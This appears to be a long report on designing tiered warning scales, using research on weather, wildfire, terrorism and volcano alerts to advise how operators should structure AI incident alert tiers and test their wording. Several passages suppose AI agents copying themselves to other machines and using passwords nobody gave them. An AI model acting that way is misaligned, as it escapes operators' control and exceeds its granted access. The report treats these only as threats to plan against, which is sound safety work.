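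The amendments that countries adopted in June 2024 instead added a top tier, the "pandemic emergency". This is an international health emergency that is spreading widely, or is at high risk of doing so, and threatens to overwhelm health systems and disrupt societies. The old declaration has been an intermediate tier since the amendments took effect in September 2025. Governments could wait for a pandemic emergency, as Japanese residents waited for the order, unless they have agreed in advance what to do at the lower declaration.

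### Buying time to prepare

The best argument for an intermediate tier is that some steps take a long time and do little harm if the danger passes. Japan acted on this argument in the same law that abolished the advisory to residents, by letting officials start preparing earlier. During Typhoon Hagibis, traffic jams on the way to shelters had made some people give up on evacuating. The law therefore allowed the national government to set up a disaster headquarters when a disaster is only likely, and governors can then have shelters opened before it strikes.

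Suppose the household from the earlier example has a 90 per cent chance of escaping in time once the higher warning comes if it hasn't prepared. Packing and fuelling the car beforehand costs 0.05 units and raises that chance to 98 per cent.

| What the household does at the middle tier | Average cost |
|---|---|
| Waits without preparing | 2.18 |
| Leaves now | 1.00 |
| Prepares, then waits | 0.65 |

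Without a middle tier, the household could only leave too early or risk leaving too late. The figures are fictional, but one Australian described following the cheapest strategy after a Watch and Act warning. The family had "everything packed ready to leave if it got worse" and had planned a route away from the fire. They were waiting for the next tier, but they were also using the middle one properly.

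For an AI emergency, preparation might mean calling the person who can authorise a shutdown, saving the logs, moving hospital or payment services to a backup, and checking that the shutdown procedure works. Each step would make a later shutdown faster or less harmful, but none would be enough against an agent that could finish its attack before the next tier took effect. In the household example, preparing and then waiting is not the cheapest choice if the chance of escaping in time stays below about 96 per cent. Operators facing a fast-moving danger should therefore stop the system at the middle tier or have no middle tier.

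### Conditions for a useful intermediate tier

The condition with the most evidence behind it is that a middle tier needs its own action. Japanese residents struggled with two notices that both meant "leave", and Australians said that an action statement would make them more likely to respond. But these findings are about what people understood or expected to do, and don't compare how similar people behaved under two versions of a scale. Western Australia's Yellow alert also suggests that people may understand an action and still not take it.

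A time limit should keep staff from using the middle tier to put off a difficult decision. OpenAI's 30-minute rule for its highest-priority alerts could serve as a model for lower tiers. Some experimental evidence supports deadlines in general. Tversky and Shafir offered students $5 to complete a long questionnaire. Sixty per cent of those with a five-day deadline returned it, compared with 42 per cent of those with three weeks and 25 per cent of those with no deadline. But completing a questionnaire is very different from responding to an emergency, and a deadline might push tired staff into a bad decision. No one has yet tested whether a time limit makes people respond better at a middle tier of a warning scale.

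When the time limit on an intermediate tier runs out before staff reach a conclusion, the default should depend on how fast the danger could grow. If an agent may be copying itself to other machines, operators should move up a tier unless they can rule that out. After odd behaviour in a contained test, they could return to normal and keep the logs. Letting every unresolved alert lapse would give staff a reason not to investigate.

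People also need to know what would move the scale up or down. The Japanese municipality with the two river marks had such a rule, and anyone could check a gauge to see how close the water was. Its residents could still wait too long, so a clear rule does not prevent delay if people are told to do the same thing at two tiers. AI companies have no such gauge and would have to tie each change of tier to an event that operators can observe. How such rules affect waiting is also untested.

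The rule for moving down a tier needs its own wording, because the same tier can call for different behaviour when the danger is rising and when it is falling. "Watch and Act" means getting ready when a fire is approaching and staying careful when it is moving away. When Australian researchers asked how a final message should show that the danger had lessened, 47 per cent of respondents chose "Reduced threat" and 20 per cent chose "All clear". The question again tested preference, but a cautious phrase makes sense for AI too, since operators who have contained one copy of an agent may not yet know whether there are others.

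The scale has to allow people to skip the middle tier, and they need to know that this can happen. When a fire starts close to a town, the first warning may be an order to leave. Operators who have only practised moving up one tier at a time may lose the first minutes of a sudden emergency waiting for a middle-tier warning that won't come.

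## Choosing and testing names, colours and instructions

A badly chosen label can make people do less than they would with no label. In a small American experiment, emergency managers recommended weaker responses to storms when the forecast included the word "advisory" or "warning". Designers have trouble noticing such problems because they already know what each level means, so they need to test the words, numbers, colours and instructions on people who don't.

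### Adding "advisory" to a weather briefing

The US National Weather Service has three main kinds of alert. A watch means that dangerous weather is possible, and a warning means that it has started or is about to. An advisory means the same as a warning, but for less serious weather. In *Do Advisories, Warnings, or Color Coding Matter to Risk Perception and Precautionary Decisions?*, Gulacsik, Joslyn and colleagues (2022) tested what the advisory and warning labels add for people who already have a written description of the weather.

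In the first experiment, 17 emergency managers from Washington State read 16 briefings about wind or snow, adapted from real emails. After each one, they rated how likely and severe the event was, how much damage it would do and how many people it would affect. They could then recommend nothing or choose from four responses. From least to most expensive, these were posting on social media, informing local organisations such as schools and hospitals, putting fire and road crews on standby, and opening an emergency operations centre. The researchers scored each answer from 0 for no response to 4 for any answer that included opening the operations centre.

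The first eight briefings contained only text. In the other eight, seven managers also saw an advisory or a warning, while ten saw a colour scale from yellow for low impact to purple for extreme impact.

| Added to the text | Managers | Average score, text only | Average score with the addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Advisory" or "warning" | 7 | 2.88 | 2.50 |
| Colour scale | 10 | 2.74 | 2.28 |

The labels had no significant effect on how likely or severe the managers thought a storm was, but the managers recommended less. Gulacsik and colleagues suspect that the word "advisory", which appeared in 56 per cent of the labelled briefings, was the reason. Managers may have taken it to mean that they could hold back resources until they knew more.

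That is plausible, but seven people is a very small sample, and the order of the briefings could also explain the result. Every manager read the text-only briefings first. By the ninth storm they may have become more sparing with expensive responses, which would explain why the scores fell by similar amounts in both groups. Giving half the managers the labelled briefings first would have separated the effect of the labels from the effect of the order.

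The second experiment avoided this problem because each person saw only one format. The 117 US residents recruited online each read 12 briefings, 49 of them with text only, 39 with labels and 29 with colours. The labels raised the average severity rating from 50 to 58 out of 100 and the average damage rating from 41 to 51, but they did not significantly change the responses people recommended.

In both experiments, people recommended stronger responses to worse storms even when they had only the text. Likewise, an AI operator with a good description of an incident may not need a label to see how serious it is. The label is more useful for triggering a response that people have agreed in advance, so a word that makes the response sound optional is a poor choice.

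### Five words for storm risk

The Storm Prediction Center, a branch of the Weather Service, grades the risk of severe thunderstorms, from lowest to highest, as marginal, slight, enhanced, moderate or high. Ernst, Ripberger and colleagues (2021), in *Colorful Language*, asked 3,006 American adults to put these words in order of risk. Only 6.8 per cent gave the official order, compared with the 0.8 per cent expected from random guessing. The most common answer, from 16.8 per cent, was slight, marginal, moderate, enhanced, high.

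The survey probably exaggerates the confusion a little. It had no "don't know" option and presented the words in random order, so some wrong answers may have come from people who skipped the question. But the same wrong order was the most common answer in three national surveys and one on Facebook. *The National Weather Service Storm Prediction Center's Convective Outlook* (Krocak, Ernst and colleagues, 2021) reports these results in its review of nine studies of the outlook's words and colours.

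"Marginal" and "slight" name different levels, but they mean nearly the same thing, and neither is worse than the other in everyday English. An AI scale with both "elevated" and "heightened" would have the same problem.

"Enhanced" is confusing because, on its own, it sounds worse than "moderate", the level above it. Before 2014, the Center's named levels were slight, moderate and high, with "see text" for anything lower. Emergency managers wanted the broad "slight" level split in two. The Center planned to call the upper part "enhanced slight", which clearly belongs between slight and moderate, but technical constraints forced it to drop "slight" from the name.

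The steps between the words are also uneven. "Moderate" normally describes something in the middle, but here it is the second-highest of five levels, and some parts of the country never receive a higher one. Emergency plans used "moderate" and "high" as thresholds, so emergency managers and the head of FEMA, the federal disaster agency, insisted that the Center keep both as they were. Designers of AI scales should therefore test their words before anyone writes procedures that depend on them.

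"High" was the only word that most people placed correctly, with more than 60 per cent putting it at the top. An ordinary word like this can work well as the name of the top level, but on Australia's fire scale High is the second-lowest of four levels. A rarer word at the top may sound more serious, but some people won't know it, as Australians pointed out about "Catastrophic".

People who are good with numbers do somewhat better, but testing is still necessary. Ernst and colleagues estimated that people with the highest numeracy scores had a 16 per cent chance of ordering the words correctly, compared with 6 per cent for those with the lowest. AI engineers would probably make many of the same mistakes.

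The Center added separate grades to its outlook in March 2026 for how intense the storms could be. It kept all five words, according to FOX Weather's *NOAA's Storm Prediction Center debuts revamp to severe weather outlooks this season* (2026).

### The plan to drop "advisory"

In 2021, the National Weather Service said it would stop using "advisory" in most of its headlines, in 2024 at the earliest. The agency's *Planned Major Change to NWS' Hazard Messaging Headlines* attributes much of the confusion over its alerts to this word. A National Weather Service notice (2023) lists questions people ask when they see the word, including "Is this a downgrade from a Watch?"

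The National Weather Service's *Hazard Simplification* proposal had two tiers, "Prepare" and "Take Action". Anything less serious would get a plain description, such as "SNOW: Hazardous travel in snow and blowing snow from 9am to 8pm". Most participants in the agency's focus groups supported dropping "advisory", but most also worried that people would pay less attention or do less without the word. The experiments by Gulacsik and colleagues give some support to the worry about attention, because labels made the public rate storms as more severe, but less support to the worry about action.

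The change has still not happened. The Service later moved the earliest date to 2025 and promised at least six months' notice. In October 2024, it renamed its wind chill alerts and introduced a "cold weather advisory", as WYDaily reported in *National Weather Service Revises Watches, Warnings and Advisories for Cold* (2024). The National Weather Service's *Public Information Statement 26-62* (2026), issued on 1 September, still included advisories among the current products.

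Software may be part of the reason. Other organisations' computers read codes inside each alert, and the National Weather Service's *Hazard Simplification Project* fact sheet warns that some of these organisations would have to adjust their systems. An AI company can make later changes easier by giving each tier a permanent internal code and storing the displayed name separately.

Meanwhile, the National Weather Service, which already used the phrase "Particularly Dangerous Situation" for some of its most serious warnings, is extending it to certain winter storms, according to X107.1's *National Weather Service to include PDS warning on some winter storms*. Readers may come to treat the phrase as an extra tier and warnings without it as less urgent.

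### Numbers instead of words

Numbering the levels makes their order clear, but only if the numbers replace the confusing words. In *Exploring the Differences in SPC Convective Outlook Interpretation*, Krocak, Ripberger and colleagues (2022) showed each of 3,000 American adults one of 15 versions of a tornado forecast and asked how concerned they would be, from 0 to 100. The table gives the median rating for each version.

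| Format | Slight, level 2 of 5, or 5% | Enhanced, level 3 of 5, or 15% | Moderate, level 4 of 5, or 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word | 50 | 65 | 50 |
| Level number | 50 | 60 | 80 |
| Percentage | 20 | 37.5 | 50 |
| Word and level number | 50 | 75 | 55 |
| Word and percentage | 20 | 50 | 45 |

When people saw only numbers, their concern rose with the danger. But people who saw "moderate risk (level 4 of 5)" were less worried than people who saw "enhanced risk (level 3 of 5)", even though the numbers showed the correct order. Only about 200 people read each version, so the exact medians are uncertain. Still, a gap of 20 points in the wrong direction is strong evidence against relying on a number to correct a poorly chosen word.

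A level number also needs to appear with the total number of levels, as in "Level 2 of 3", which is still short enough to say over the phone. "Level 2" alone could be near the bottom of a scale or one step from the top. The direction of a scale can also be unclear, since DEFCON counts down, with 1 as the most urgent state.

Percentages caused much less concern than level numbers. A 30 per cent chance of a tornado worried people no more than "level 2 of 5". That could be a problem for AI alerts, whose thresholds may be very low. An engineer woken at night by an alert with a 3 per cent chance of being real might go back to sleep, even though the agreed threshold was 1 per cent.

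Percentages help people understand how likely a danger is. *The impact of probabilistic tornado warnings on risk perceptions and responses* (Qin, Joslyn and colleagues, 2023) compared five ways of showing tornado probabilities with the Weather Service's usual warning, an outline on a map. People who saw probabilities understood the likelihood better and trusted the warning more.

Whether they also made better decisions depended on the threshold. When the outline marked a 10 per cent chance of a tornado, people who saw probabilities made fewer correct decisions about sheltering at low probabilities and more at high ones. When it marked roughly 30 per cent, they did better overall. People who see a percentage can apply their own threshold, which may be higher than the designer's. Qin and colleagues also interviewed people with experience of tornadoes, who said they would not shelter at a 10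 per cent chance. They would look for information and share it, which are realistic actions for a low tier.

### One colour for two kinds of danger

British weather warnings combine likelihood and impact in a single colour. A red warning always means that a severe impact is likely. An amber warning can mean that a medium impact is likely or that a severe one is possible but unlikely, and most people see only the colour.

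Taylor, Summers and colleagues (2023), in *The effect of likelihood and impact information on public response*, tested how people respond when told whether an amber warning means a likely, medium impact or an unlikely, severe one. They showed wind warnings to 550 people from London and from Yorkshire and the Humber. Some saw only colours, while others also read how likely and severe the impact would be, with or without a grid showing where the warning fell. Among those given the extra information, concern, trust in the warning and intention to take protective action were all highest for red, lower for amber with a likely, medium impact, and lowest for amber with an unlikely, severe impact.

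Leaving out the likelihood would hide this difference, even though people should act differently under the two kinds of amber. The Met Office, which issues the warnings, suggests cancelling journeys that aren't urgent when the impact is medium, and sheltering for an extended period when it is high. An AI scale would have the same fault if one tier covered both a probable leak of a minor password and a small chance that a model had copied itself. The two dangers should have different tiers if they need different responses. Otherwise, the alert can give the instruction before the likelihood, so that a low figure doesn't look like a reason to ignore the instruction.

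Better information may also leave decisions unchanged. Taylor and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which the grid increased people's understanding and trust but didn't improve their choices about whether to pay for protection.

### Colours for order, not probability

In the survey by Ernst and colleagues, people ordered the storm outlook's colours somewhat better than its words. The official order, from lowest to highest risk, is green, yellow, orange, red, magenta, and 11.7 per cent chose it. Another 15.9 per cent swapped only the top two, putting red above magenta. People might have done better if they had seen the outlook's map, where rings of colour surround the area of greatest risk.

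People expect red to mark the most severe level, and a three-tier scale can meet that expectation with yellow, orange and red. Designers usually need purple, magenta or black only because their scale has too many levels, and they then have to teach people that red is not the highest.

Colours may also make people take the lower tiers less seriously. Emergency managers in the experiment by Gulacsik and colleagues gave storms an average likelihood rating of 65 out of 100 with the colour scale, compared with 72 for text alone. The drop came mainly at yellow and orange. They also rated the storms less severe and less damaging with the colour scale, although they had again seen the text-only briefings first. Among the public, colours widened the gap between responses to minor and extreme storms. The average score was 0.72 for the mildest storms and 3.38 for the worst.

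A wider gap is useful if people were overreacting to minor storms, but otherwise it is harmful. The experiments can't show whether people were overreacting, because the researchers had no correct response to compare the answers with. A test of an AI scale should include a correct response for every scenario.

Using colours to show probability is riskier. Qin and colleagues tested five tornado formats, and the colours used in two of them led to several misunderstandings. Colours can show which tier is higher but not by how much. Gulacsik and colleagues describe how this could mislead somebody, who may know that orange is worse than green but take orange to mean an 80 per cent chance when the forecaster meant 40 per cent.

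It isn't clear whether adding colours to words helps people rank the words. One study in the review by Krocak and colleagues found that people did best with words and colours together, while another found no consistent improvement. Colours are also useless in a phone call and unreliable for colour-blind people, so each tier needs a name that works without them.

### Saying what to do

Instructions have better experimental support than any particular word or colour. Sutton, Fischer and Wood (2021), in *Tornado Warning Guidance and Graphics*, started with the Weather Service's automatic tornado warnings on Twitter, which named the places at risk and showed a map and the likely damage, but did not tell people how to protect themselves. The researchers made versions with instructions in the text, the picture, both or neither, and tested them on 273 university students.

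Instructions helped students understand the warning and decide what to do. Students also became more confident that they could follow the advice and that it would keep them safe. None of them faced a tornado, so the experiment can't show whether instructions would have led more of them to take shelter.

Describing the danger more vividly may not be enough to change what people do. *Responses to severe weather warnings and affective decision-making* describes a field experiment during real threats of bad weather, in which people were randomly assigned standard warnings or warnings that also described the likely impacts. Adding the impacts did not make people change their behaviour more often. People responded more when the warning came closer to the event.

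Instructions also have to be specific. Gulacsik and colleagues gave the public official definitions with the instructions "take protective action" for a warning and "use caution" for an advisory. A colleague can see whether somebody has revoked an agent's passwords, but not whether they are using caution or staying vigilant.

Sutton and colleagues list five things that an effective warning contains: the hazard, what to do, the location, the timing and who sent it. When people have little time to read, the most important information should probably come first. An alert to AI operators might read as follows:

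> Level 2 of 3. Cut network access for agent group 14 now. Confirm to the duty manager by 02:20. An agent in this group used a password that nobody gave it. Sent by Security Monitoring.

The screen around the message matters too. The University at Albany's *Cluttered TV Weather Warnings Can Distract from Life-saving Details* reports that viewers of test warnings spent much less time on the text when the layout was cluttered, and that background images drew more attention than the text in every version. An alert shown beside six charts on a dashboard will probably have the same problem.

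### A test in three steps

Designers can test an AI scale in three steps, starting with the cheapest.

The first step is to show people the labels in random order, without explanation, and ask them to arrange the labels from least to most serious. They should be able to answer "don't know". With three labels, someone who guesses will get the order right one time in six, so even a scale that half the people order correctly needs better words. If people often swap the same two labels, one of the two should be removed.

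The second step is to show people one tier at a time and ask them to pick the right action from a list that also includes the actions for the other tiers and some plausible wrong answers. Testing some people before training and others a month after it will show which meanings are obvious and which people forget.

The third step is to give people realistic scenarios and a time limit. Some alerts should be false, and some emergencies should start at the top tier. The researchers should record what each person does and how long they take. Here are fictional results from such a test.

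| Tier shown | Kept watching | Restricted access | Shut down |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: keep watching | 70% | 26% | 4% |
| 2: restrict access | 63% | 31% | 6% |
| 3: shut down | 5% | 15% | 80% |

People treated tiers 1 and 2 almost alike. Before merging them, the designer should run the scenarios again with each tier's instruction at the top of the alert. If people now restrict access at tier 2, the label was the problem and the tier can stay. If most still only watch, the designer should merge the two tiers and decide which action the merged tier requires. Adopting the more popular action would be dangerous if the evidence at tier 2 justifies a restriction.

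### How many people to test

Suppose 50 per cent of people choose the correct action with the old wording, and the designer hopes that new wording will raise this to 65 per cent. Each person sees only one version. The number needed in each group is approximately

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the two proportions. The 7.84 comes from two conventional choices. The test should have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the improvement if it is real (its power), and only a 5 per cent chance of reporting a difference if there is none (its significance level). The calculation is

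7.84 × (0.25 + 0.2275) / 0.0225 = 166.4,

so each group needs about 167 people, or 334 in total. Smaller improvements require far larger groups.

| Correct with old wording | Correct with new wording | People per group |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 385 |
| 50% | 65% | 167 |
| 50% | 70% | 91 |
| 50% | 80% | 36 |

An online survey can easily recruit 334 members of the public. A large company could also find that many engineers, but it may have only 30 people who respond to AI alerts.

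### When there are only a few dozen operators

Splitting 30 operators into two groups of 15 would reveal only very large differences. A better test would have every operator try both versions, with different but equally difficult scenarios. Half should start with the old version and half with the new one, a precaution missing from the experiment with 17 emergency managers. Leaving a few weeks between the two sessions would make operators less likely to mix up the versions.

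The designer then looks at the operators who were right with only one version. Suppose there are nine, and eight of them were right only with the new wording. If the wording made no difference, a split at least that lopsided in either direction would happen about 4 per cent of the time. So thirty people can provide useful evidence of a large improvement, but not of a small one.

A small test is also a good way to find serious faults. If 10 per cent of operators would misread a label in a certain way, the chance that at least one in a group of 30 will do so is 1 − 0.9³⁰, or 96 per cent. Asking operators to explain their choices aloud helps to reveal why they made a mistake. The designer can test the label on ten people, rewrite it and test it on the next ten, instead of using all 30 on the first draft.

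Engineers from other teams can do the first two steps, so the operators are fresh for the scenarios. The engineers can't replace the operators altogether, though. Emergency managers and the public reacted differently to "advisory", perhaps because the managers had seen the word so often. Companies that share a scale could also run the same scenarios and combine their results.

The designer should set a pass mark before the test and allow for uncertainty in the result. If 24 of 30 operators respond correctly, the success rate is 80 per cent, but the true rate among similar operators could plausibly be from 63 to 90 per cent. For a tier that means "shut down now", six wrong answers out of 30 are enough reason to rewrite the instruction, even if it did significantly better than the previous version.

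## Why officials hesitate to raise or lower a tier

An official who changes a tier can be wrong in public. Raising it may close offices and empty hotels over a threat that never appears, and lowering it may look reckless if an attack follows a week later. Fear of either mistake can keep officials from changing a tier, regardless of the evidence. In the United States, officials left a colour-coded terrorism alert unchanged for its last four and a half years. Volcano observatories have often raised their alert levels only after an eruption had begun.

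### Whose costs set the threshold

The cost-loss rule counts everyone's losses, but the official who sets the tier bears only a small part of them. That official may also be affected much more by a missed emergency than by a false alarm, or the reverse.

Suppose a high tier costs a country $50 million a week in extra security, which would prevent $5 billion of harm if an attack came. Keeping the tier is worthwhile as long as the chance of an attack in a given week is above 50 million divided by 5 billion, or 1 per cent. Let a be the share of the cost that the official personally feels, perhaps through complaints from mayors, and b the share of the harm, through public inquiries and a ruined career. The official's own threshold is then

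(a / b) × 1 per cent.

If an official bears 2 per cent of the cost of a raised tier but 20 per cent of the harm from an accident, the threshold for keeping the tier falls to a tenth of its proper level, to 0.1 per cent. The official will then keep the tier long after it has stopped being worth its cost to the country. Someone who bears a larger share of the cost than of the harm makes the opposite error. A company that suspends its AI service loses all of the revenue but might bear only a tenth of the harm from an accident, so if it considered only its own losses, it would wait until the probability of an accident was ten times the proper threshold. These figures are fictional, but they illustrate how the same kind of self-interest can make one official too slow to lower a tier and another too slow to raise it.

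Officials also hesitate to lower a tier because an alert can continue without anyone approving it, while the person who ends it is easy to blame if an emergency follows.

### The American colour code

The United States introduced its terrorism colour code in March 2002, six months after the 11 September attacks. The Congressional Research Service's *Homeland Security Advisory System* lists five levels: low (green), guarded (blue), elevated (yellow), high (orange) and severe (red). Each level required federal agencies to take protective measures, although according to NOAA's *Security Advisory*, a copy of the code on a government weather site, agency heads worked out the details. At orange, agencies had to restrict buildings to essential staff and consider moving or cancelling public events. Red could mean closing government offices and redirecting transport.

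The secretary of homeland security set the level in consultation with a council of cabinet members and agency heads. They considered whether a threat was credible, corroborated, specific and imminent, and how grave the consequences might be. These criteria were sensible, but they included no threshold for how much evidence justified orange.

The level started at yellow. A chronology by DHS, the Department of Homeland Security, records every change after that.

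| Raised on | Covered | Level | Time at that level | Reason given for lowering it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 September 2002 | Whole country | Orange | 14 days | Intelligence review, 11 September anniversary over, plots disrupted |
| 7 February 2003 | Whole country | Orange | 20 days | Intelligence review, counter-terrorism work, end of the Hajj period |
| 17 March 2003 | Whole country | Orange | 30 days | Intelligence review |
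| 20 May 2003 | Whole country | Orange | 10 days | Fewer warning signs, Memorial Day over |
| 21 December 2003 | Whole country | Orange | 19 days | Intelligence review, holidays over |
| 1 August 2004 | Financial firms in and around New York and Washington | Orange | 101 days | Permanent protection in place |
| 7 July 2005 | Mass transit | Orange | 36 days | Long-term security measures in place |
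| 10 August 2006 | Flights from Britain | Red | 3 days | None listed; lowered only to orange |
| 10 August 2006 | All other commercial flights | Orange | Over 4½ years | Never lowered |

Four of the five national alerts ended after a date that had worried officials, such as an anniversary or a holiday. Once the date had passed, officials had a reason to step down that anyone could understand. The alerts for banks and mass transit lasted longer and ended once permanent security had replaced temporary measures, so DHS could lower the colour without removing the protection. The aviation alert had no natural end date, and it was still at orange when DHS abolished the code in April 2011. DHS did not change it even after an attempt to blow up an airliner on Christmas Day 2009, when red was the only higher tier left.

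Green and blue were never used nationally. The code was designed with green as the normal state and four tiers above it, but yellow was normal in practice, so only orange and red signaled a raised alert. The former secretary Michael Chertoff, quoted by Deseret News, thought the lower levels were unlikely to be reached "in any reasonable period of time". A secretary who declared green would have promised the country that the risk was low and gained little from it. The measures for green and blue were also ones a well-run agency takes anyway, such as training staff and updating procedures.

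### The price of an orange alert

The code bound only federal agencies, but many local governments had procedures that started automatically when the federal level changed. At orange, some cities cancelled police leave, added port patrols and switched on surveillance cameras. The US Conference of Mayors surveyed 145 cities and estimated that a heightened alert cost an extra $70 million a week, according to the Congressional Research Service. If that figure held for all 93 days of national orange alerts, the total was about $930 million. These figures may be too high, since local governments were asking Washington to pay.

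The alerts also hurt tourism in Washington, New York and Chicago, and some schools cancelled trips to Washington. Yet local officials often got very little information from them. DHS usually gave no target or location, and the police chief of Portland, Maine, said he learned of changes from CNN and received official notice eight hours later.

These complaints may explain why DHS never put the whole country on orange again after January 2004. It had already issued general warnings about al-Qaeda in September and November 2003 while keeping the level at yellow. By 2011, officials were saying that they could tailor security better without changing the code (Thomas and Ryan, *DHS to Scrap Color Code Terror Alerts by April*, 2011). That was probably good for security, but it meant people could no longer tell much from the colour about what the government was doing.

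### Fewer levels and a way down

In July 2009, Janet Napolitano, the new secretary, gave a task force 60 days to review the code. Deseret News reports that the task force's balance of Democrats and Republicans, mayors, governors and police executives was also meant to provide "political cover" for any change.

Government Executive's *Task force proposes new three-level alert system* (2009) reports that the task force split evenly on whether DHS should keep its colour code. Half found colours "sufficiently clear, powerful and easily understood" to keep, while the other half thought the code had lost so much credibility that DHS should abandon it. They agreed that any scale DHS kept should have fewer levels. They recommended three, with "guarded" as the permanent baseline and "elevated" and "high alert" above it. That left two tiers above the baseline, the same number officials had actually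 been using.

The Homeland Security Advisory Council's *Summary of Teleconference Held on September 15, 2009* records the discussion of the task force's findings. Co-chair Fran Townsend said the code had worked reasonably well for emergency services but poorly for the public. She added that members felt the level went up without necessarily having "a system for going down". They had discussed whether it should drop automatically or when certain conditions were met. William Webster, the other co-chair, said the burden should fall on those who wanted to keep an alert in place. Even the council seemed unsure of the current level. One member thought New York and Washington had been on orange since 2001, and Webster replied that he thought most of the country was on yellow.

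An experienced committee recommended three levels based on its own judgement, and nobody tested the recommendation on the public. The complaint about lowering the alert level has better support, because the aviation alert had by then been at orange for three years.

### Alerts with an end date

Napolitano went further than the task force and dropped the permanent level. She told reporters that the code had "faded in utility, except for late-night comics" (The Washington Times, 2011). Under the replacement, the National Terrorism Advisory System, DHS would issue an alert only when it had information about a specific or credible threat. The White House's *The New National Terrorism Advisory System* (2011) said each alert would summarise the threat, say what the government was doing, tell people how to protect themselves and carry an end date. Sacramento County's *The National Terrorism Advisory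 System (NTAS)* explains that the secretary can amend, extend or cancel an alert before it expires.

Officials could issue an "elevated" alert for a credible threat without a clear time or place, or an "imminent" alert for a specific and impending one. The cut from five colours to two alerts removed no tier that the country had ever used, so it was a smaller change than it looked. The bigger change was that officials no longer had to keep a level in force at all times.

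DHS then issued no alerts for more than four years, a period that included the 2013 Boston Marathon bombing. Its *Update to the National Terrorism Advisory System* says that no threat had met the standard for an alert. In *Silent Warning*, Brush (2014) still judged the system effective, partly because it could lead to intelligence bulletins and threat assessments as well as alerts. Brush coordinated the system at DHS and so had a stake in that verdict, but also warned that a system the public had never seen in use might lack credibility when people most needed it.

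In December 2015, DHS added a third form of notice, the "Bulletin", below its two alerts, as ASDWA's *DHS Modifies Threat Alert System* (2015) reported. It describes general trends in terrorism when the evidence does not justify an alert. The old code had similar information bulletins for operators of critical infrastructure about matters below the threshold for a warning, according to DHS's *Current National Threat Level is elevated*.

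The addition of the Bulletin suggests that a designer has cut too many tiers when officials regularly have something to tell people but no tier low enough to use. But the problem may instead have been the threshold for an elevated alert, which DHS could have lowered. The Bulletin also does little to meet the test that each tier needs its own action, since its advice is mostly to stay informed and report suspicious activity.

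Officials have used the Bulletin far more readily than the alerts. Security Magazine's *DHS issues national terrorism alert due to recent acts of targeted violence* describes the seventh Bulletin since January 2021. It warned of a "continued heightened threat environment" and replaced a Bulletin that was about to expire. A series of renewals can last as long as the old orange alert, though someone must write a new justification each time. The headline also calls the Bulletin an "alert", the word DHS reserves for its two higher tiers.

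Expiry dates create the opposite problem when nobody renews the warning. DHS's *National Terrorism Advisory System Bulletin* (2025) warned in June of a heightened threat because of the conflict with Iran, and expired on 22 September. When the United States and Israel attacked Iran in February 2026, no advisory was in force. The Independent's *DHS hasn't published a threat report since Trump took office* (2026) reports that there was still none in mid-March, after several violent attacks in the United States. DHS said it was actively monitoring the situation. HSToday's *Iran Strike Operation Epic Fury Underway* (2026) noted that a message on the system's website attributed the lack of updates since 17 February to a lapse in government funding. The public could not tell whether the lack of an advisory meant that the danger was low, that officials disagreed or that nobody was maintaining the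 page.

### Volcano alert levels

Volcano observatories offer a larger set of decisions to study. Their scientists typically use a scale of numbers or colours to show how restless a volcano is, and local officials use it to decide on exclusion zones and evacuations. The geographer Carina Fearnley interviewed scientists at five American observatories and concluded in 2013 that they considered social and environmental risks as well as the volcano's behaviour when choosing a level.

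In *An analysis of the issuance of volcanic alert levels during volcanic crises*, Winson, Costa and colleagues (2014) compared alert levels with 194 eruptions at 60 volcanoes in 11 countries between 1990 and 2013. They followed the alert levels from 30 days before each eruption until it ended.

| What happened to the alert level | Eruptions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody raised it | 75 | 39% |
| Scientists first raised it after the eruption had begun | 76 | 39% |
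| Scientists raised it, then lowered it before the eruption | 5 | 3% |
| Scientists raised it before the eruption, but not to the highest level | 28 | 14% |
| Scientists raised it in steps to a suitably high level | 10 | 5% |

Winson and colleagues counted the last two rows as appropriate, which gives a success rate of 19 or 20 per cent depending on rounding. They suspect that scientists hesitate partly because an alert may worry the public, slow tourism and make communication harder.

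But hesitation can't explain all of the failures. About four-fifths of the eruptions were small, and small eruptions may give little or no warning. For larger ones, the success rate was about 30 per cent. Equipment also made a large difference. Volcanoes with one or two nearby seismometers had appropriate levels before 14 per cent of eruptions, compared with 43 per cent for those with three or four and better supporting instruments.

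The evidence that scientists consider the consequences when setting alert levels is indirect. In one densely populated country, alert levels were appropriate before 45 per cent of eruptions at volcanoes with more than a million people within 30 kilometres, and before about 21 per cent at other volcanoes. Winson and colleagues think decision-makers were responding to the number of people at risk. But volcanoes near large cities may also have better instruments, and the pattern was much weaker across all 11 countries studied.

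Sinabung in Indonesia is a clearer example. In 2013, the national volcano agency kept its alert below the highest level even when ash columns reached 7 to 10 kilometres, because there was little risk to people on the ground. It waited to raise the alert until a lava dome at the summit was likely to collapse and the danger justified an evacuation. This was a reasonable way to time an evacuation, but anyone who took the alert level as a measure of the volcano's activity would have been misled.

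Winson and colleagues recommend raising levels more freely because they found 151 missed or late alerts and only five premature ones. That comparison leaves out the third of all alerts that were not followed by an eruption. They count those alerts as correct because the volcano was restless, which makes 55 per cent of all alerts appropriate. Counting them as false alarms would lower the figure to about 22 per cent. People who lost income because of those alerts, such as hotel owners, would probably prefer the second calculation. The study doesn't measure the harm from unnecessary alerts, so it can show that observatories are often late but not how many more false alarms they should accept.

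### Compulsory and advisory tiers

A tier that requires action, as OpenAI's highest-priority alert does, gets a fast and predictable response. But each compulsory measure makes declaring the tier more disruptive, so officials may wait for stronger evidence or warn people in some other way without changing the tier.

Declaring an advisory tier has less serious consequences, so officials can do it earlier, but people may ignore it. When the homeland security secretary advised Philadelphia to close a street by Independence Hall, the mayor refused because of traffic and tourism. The label can also make people more likely to ignore the warning, as "advisory" may have done with American emergency managers.

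A designer can combine the two by making only those steps compulsory that cause little disruption and can be reversed. For an AI emergency, a tier might automatically start preparations for a shutdown and block new tasks for one group of agents. An official could declare that tier on fairly weak evidence without closing a service that hospitals use. But somebody would still have to decide on the more disruptive steps during the emergency, when there is the least time to debate them.

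### Rules for stepping down

If an alert has an expiry date, officials have to act to extend it, whereas American aviation stayed at orange because they had to act to lower it. But an alert can expire while the danger continues. An AI company should be especially careful about letting restrictions expire, since undiscovered copies of an agent may still be running. It could let a public notice lapse automatically but require a decision before operators restore an agent's access, though whoever makes that decision will again have a reason to delay it.

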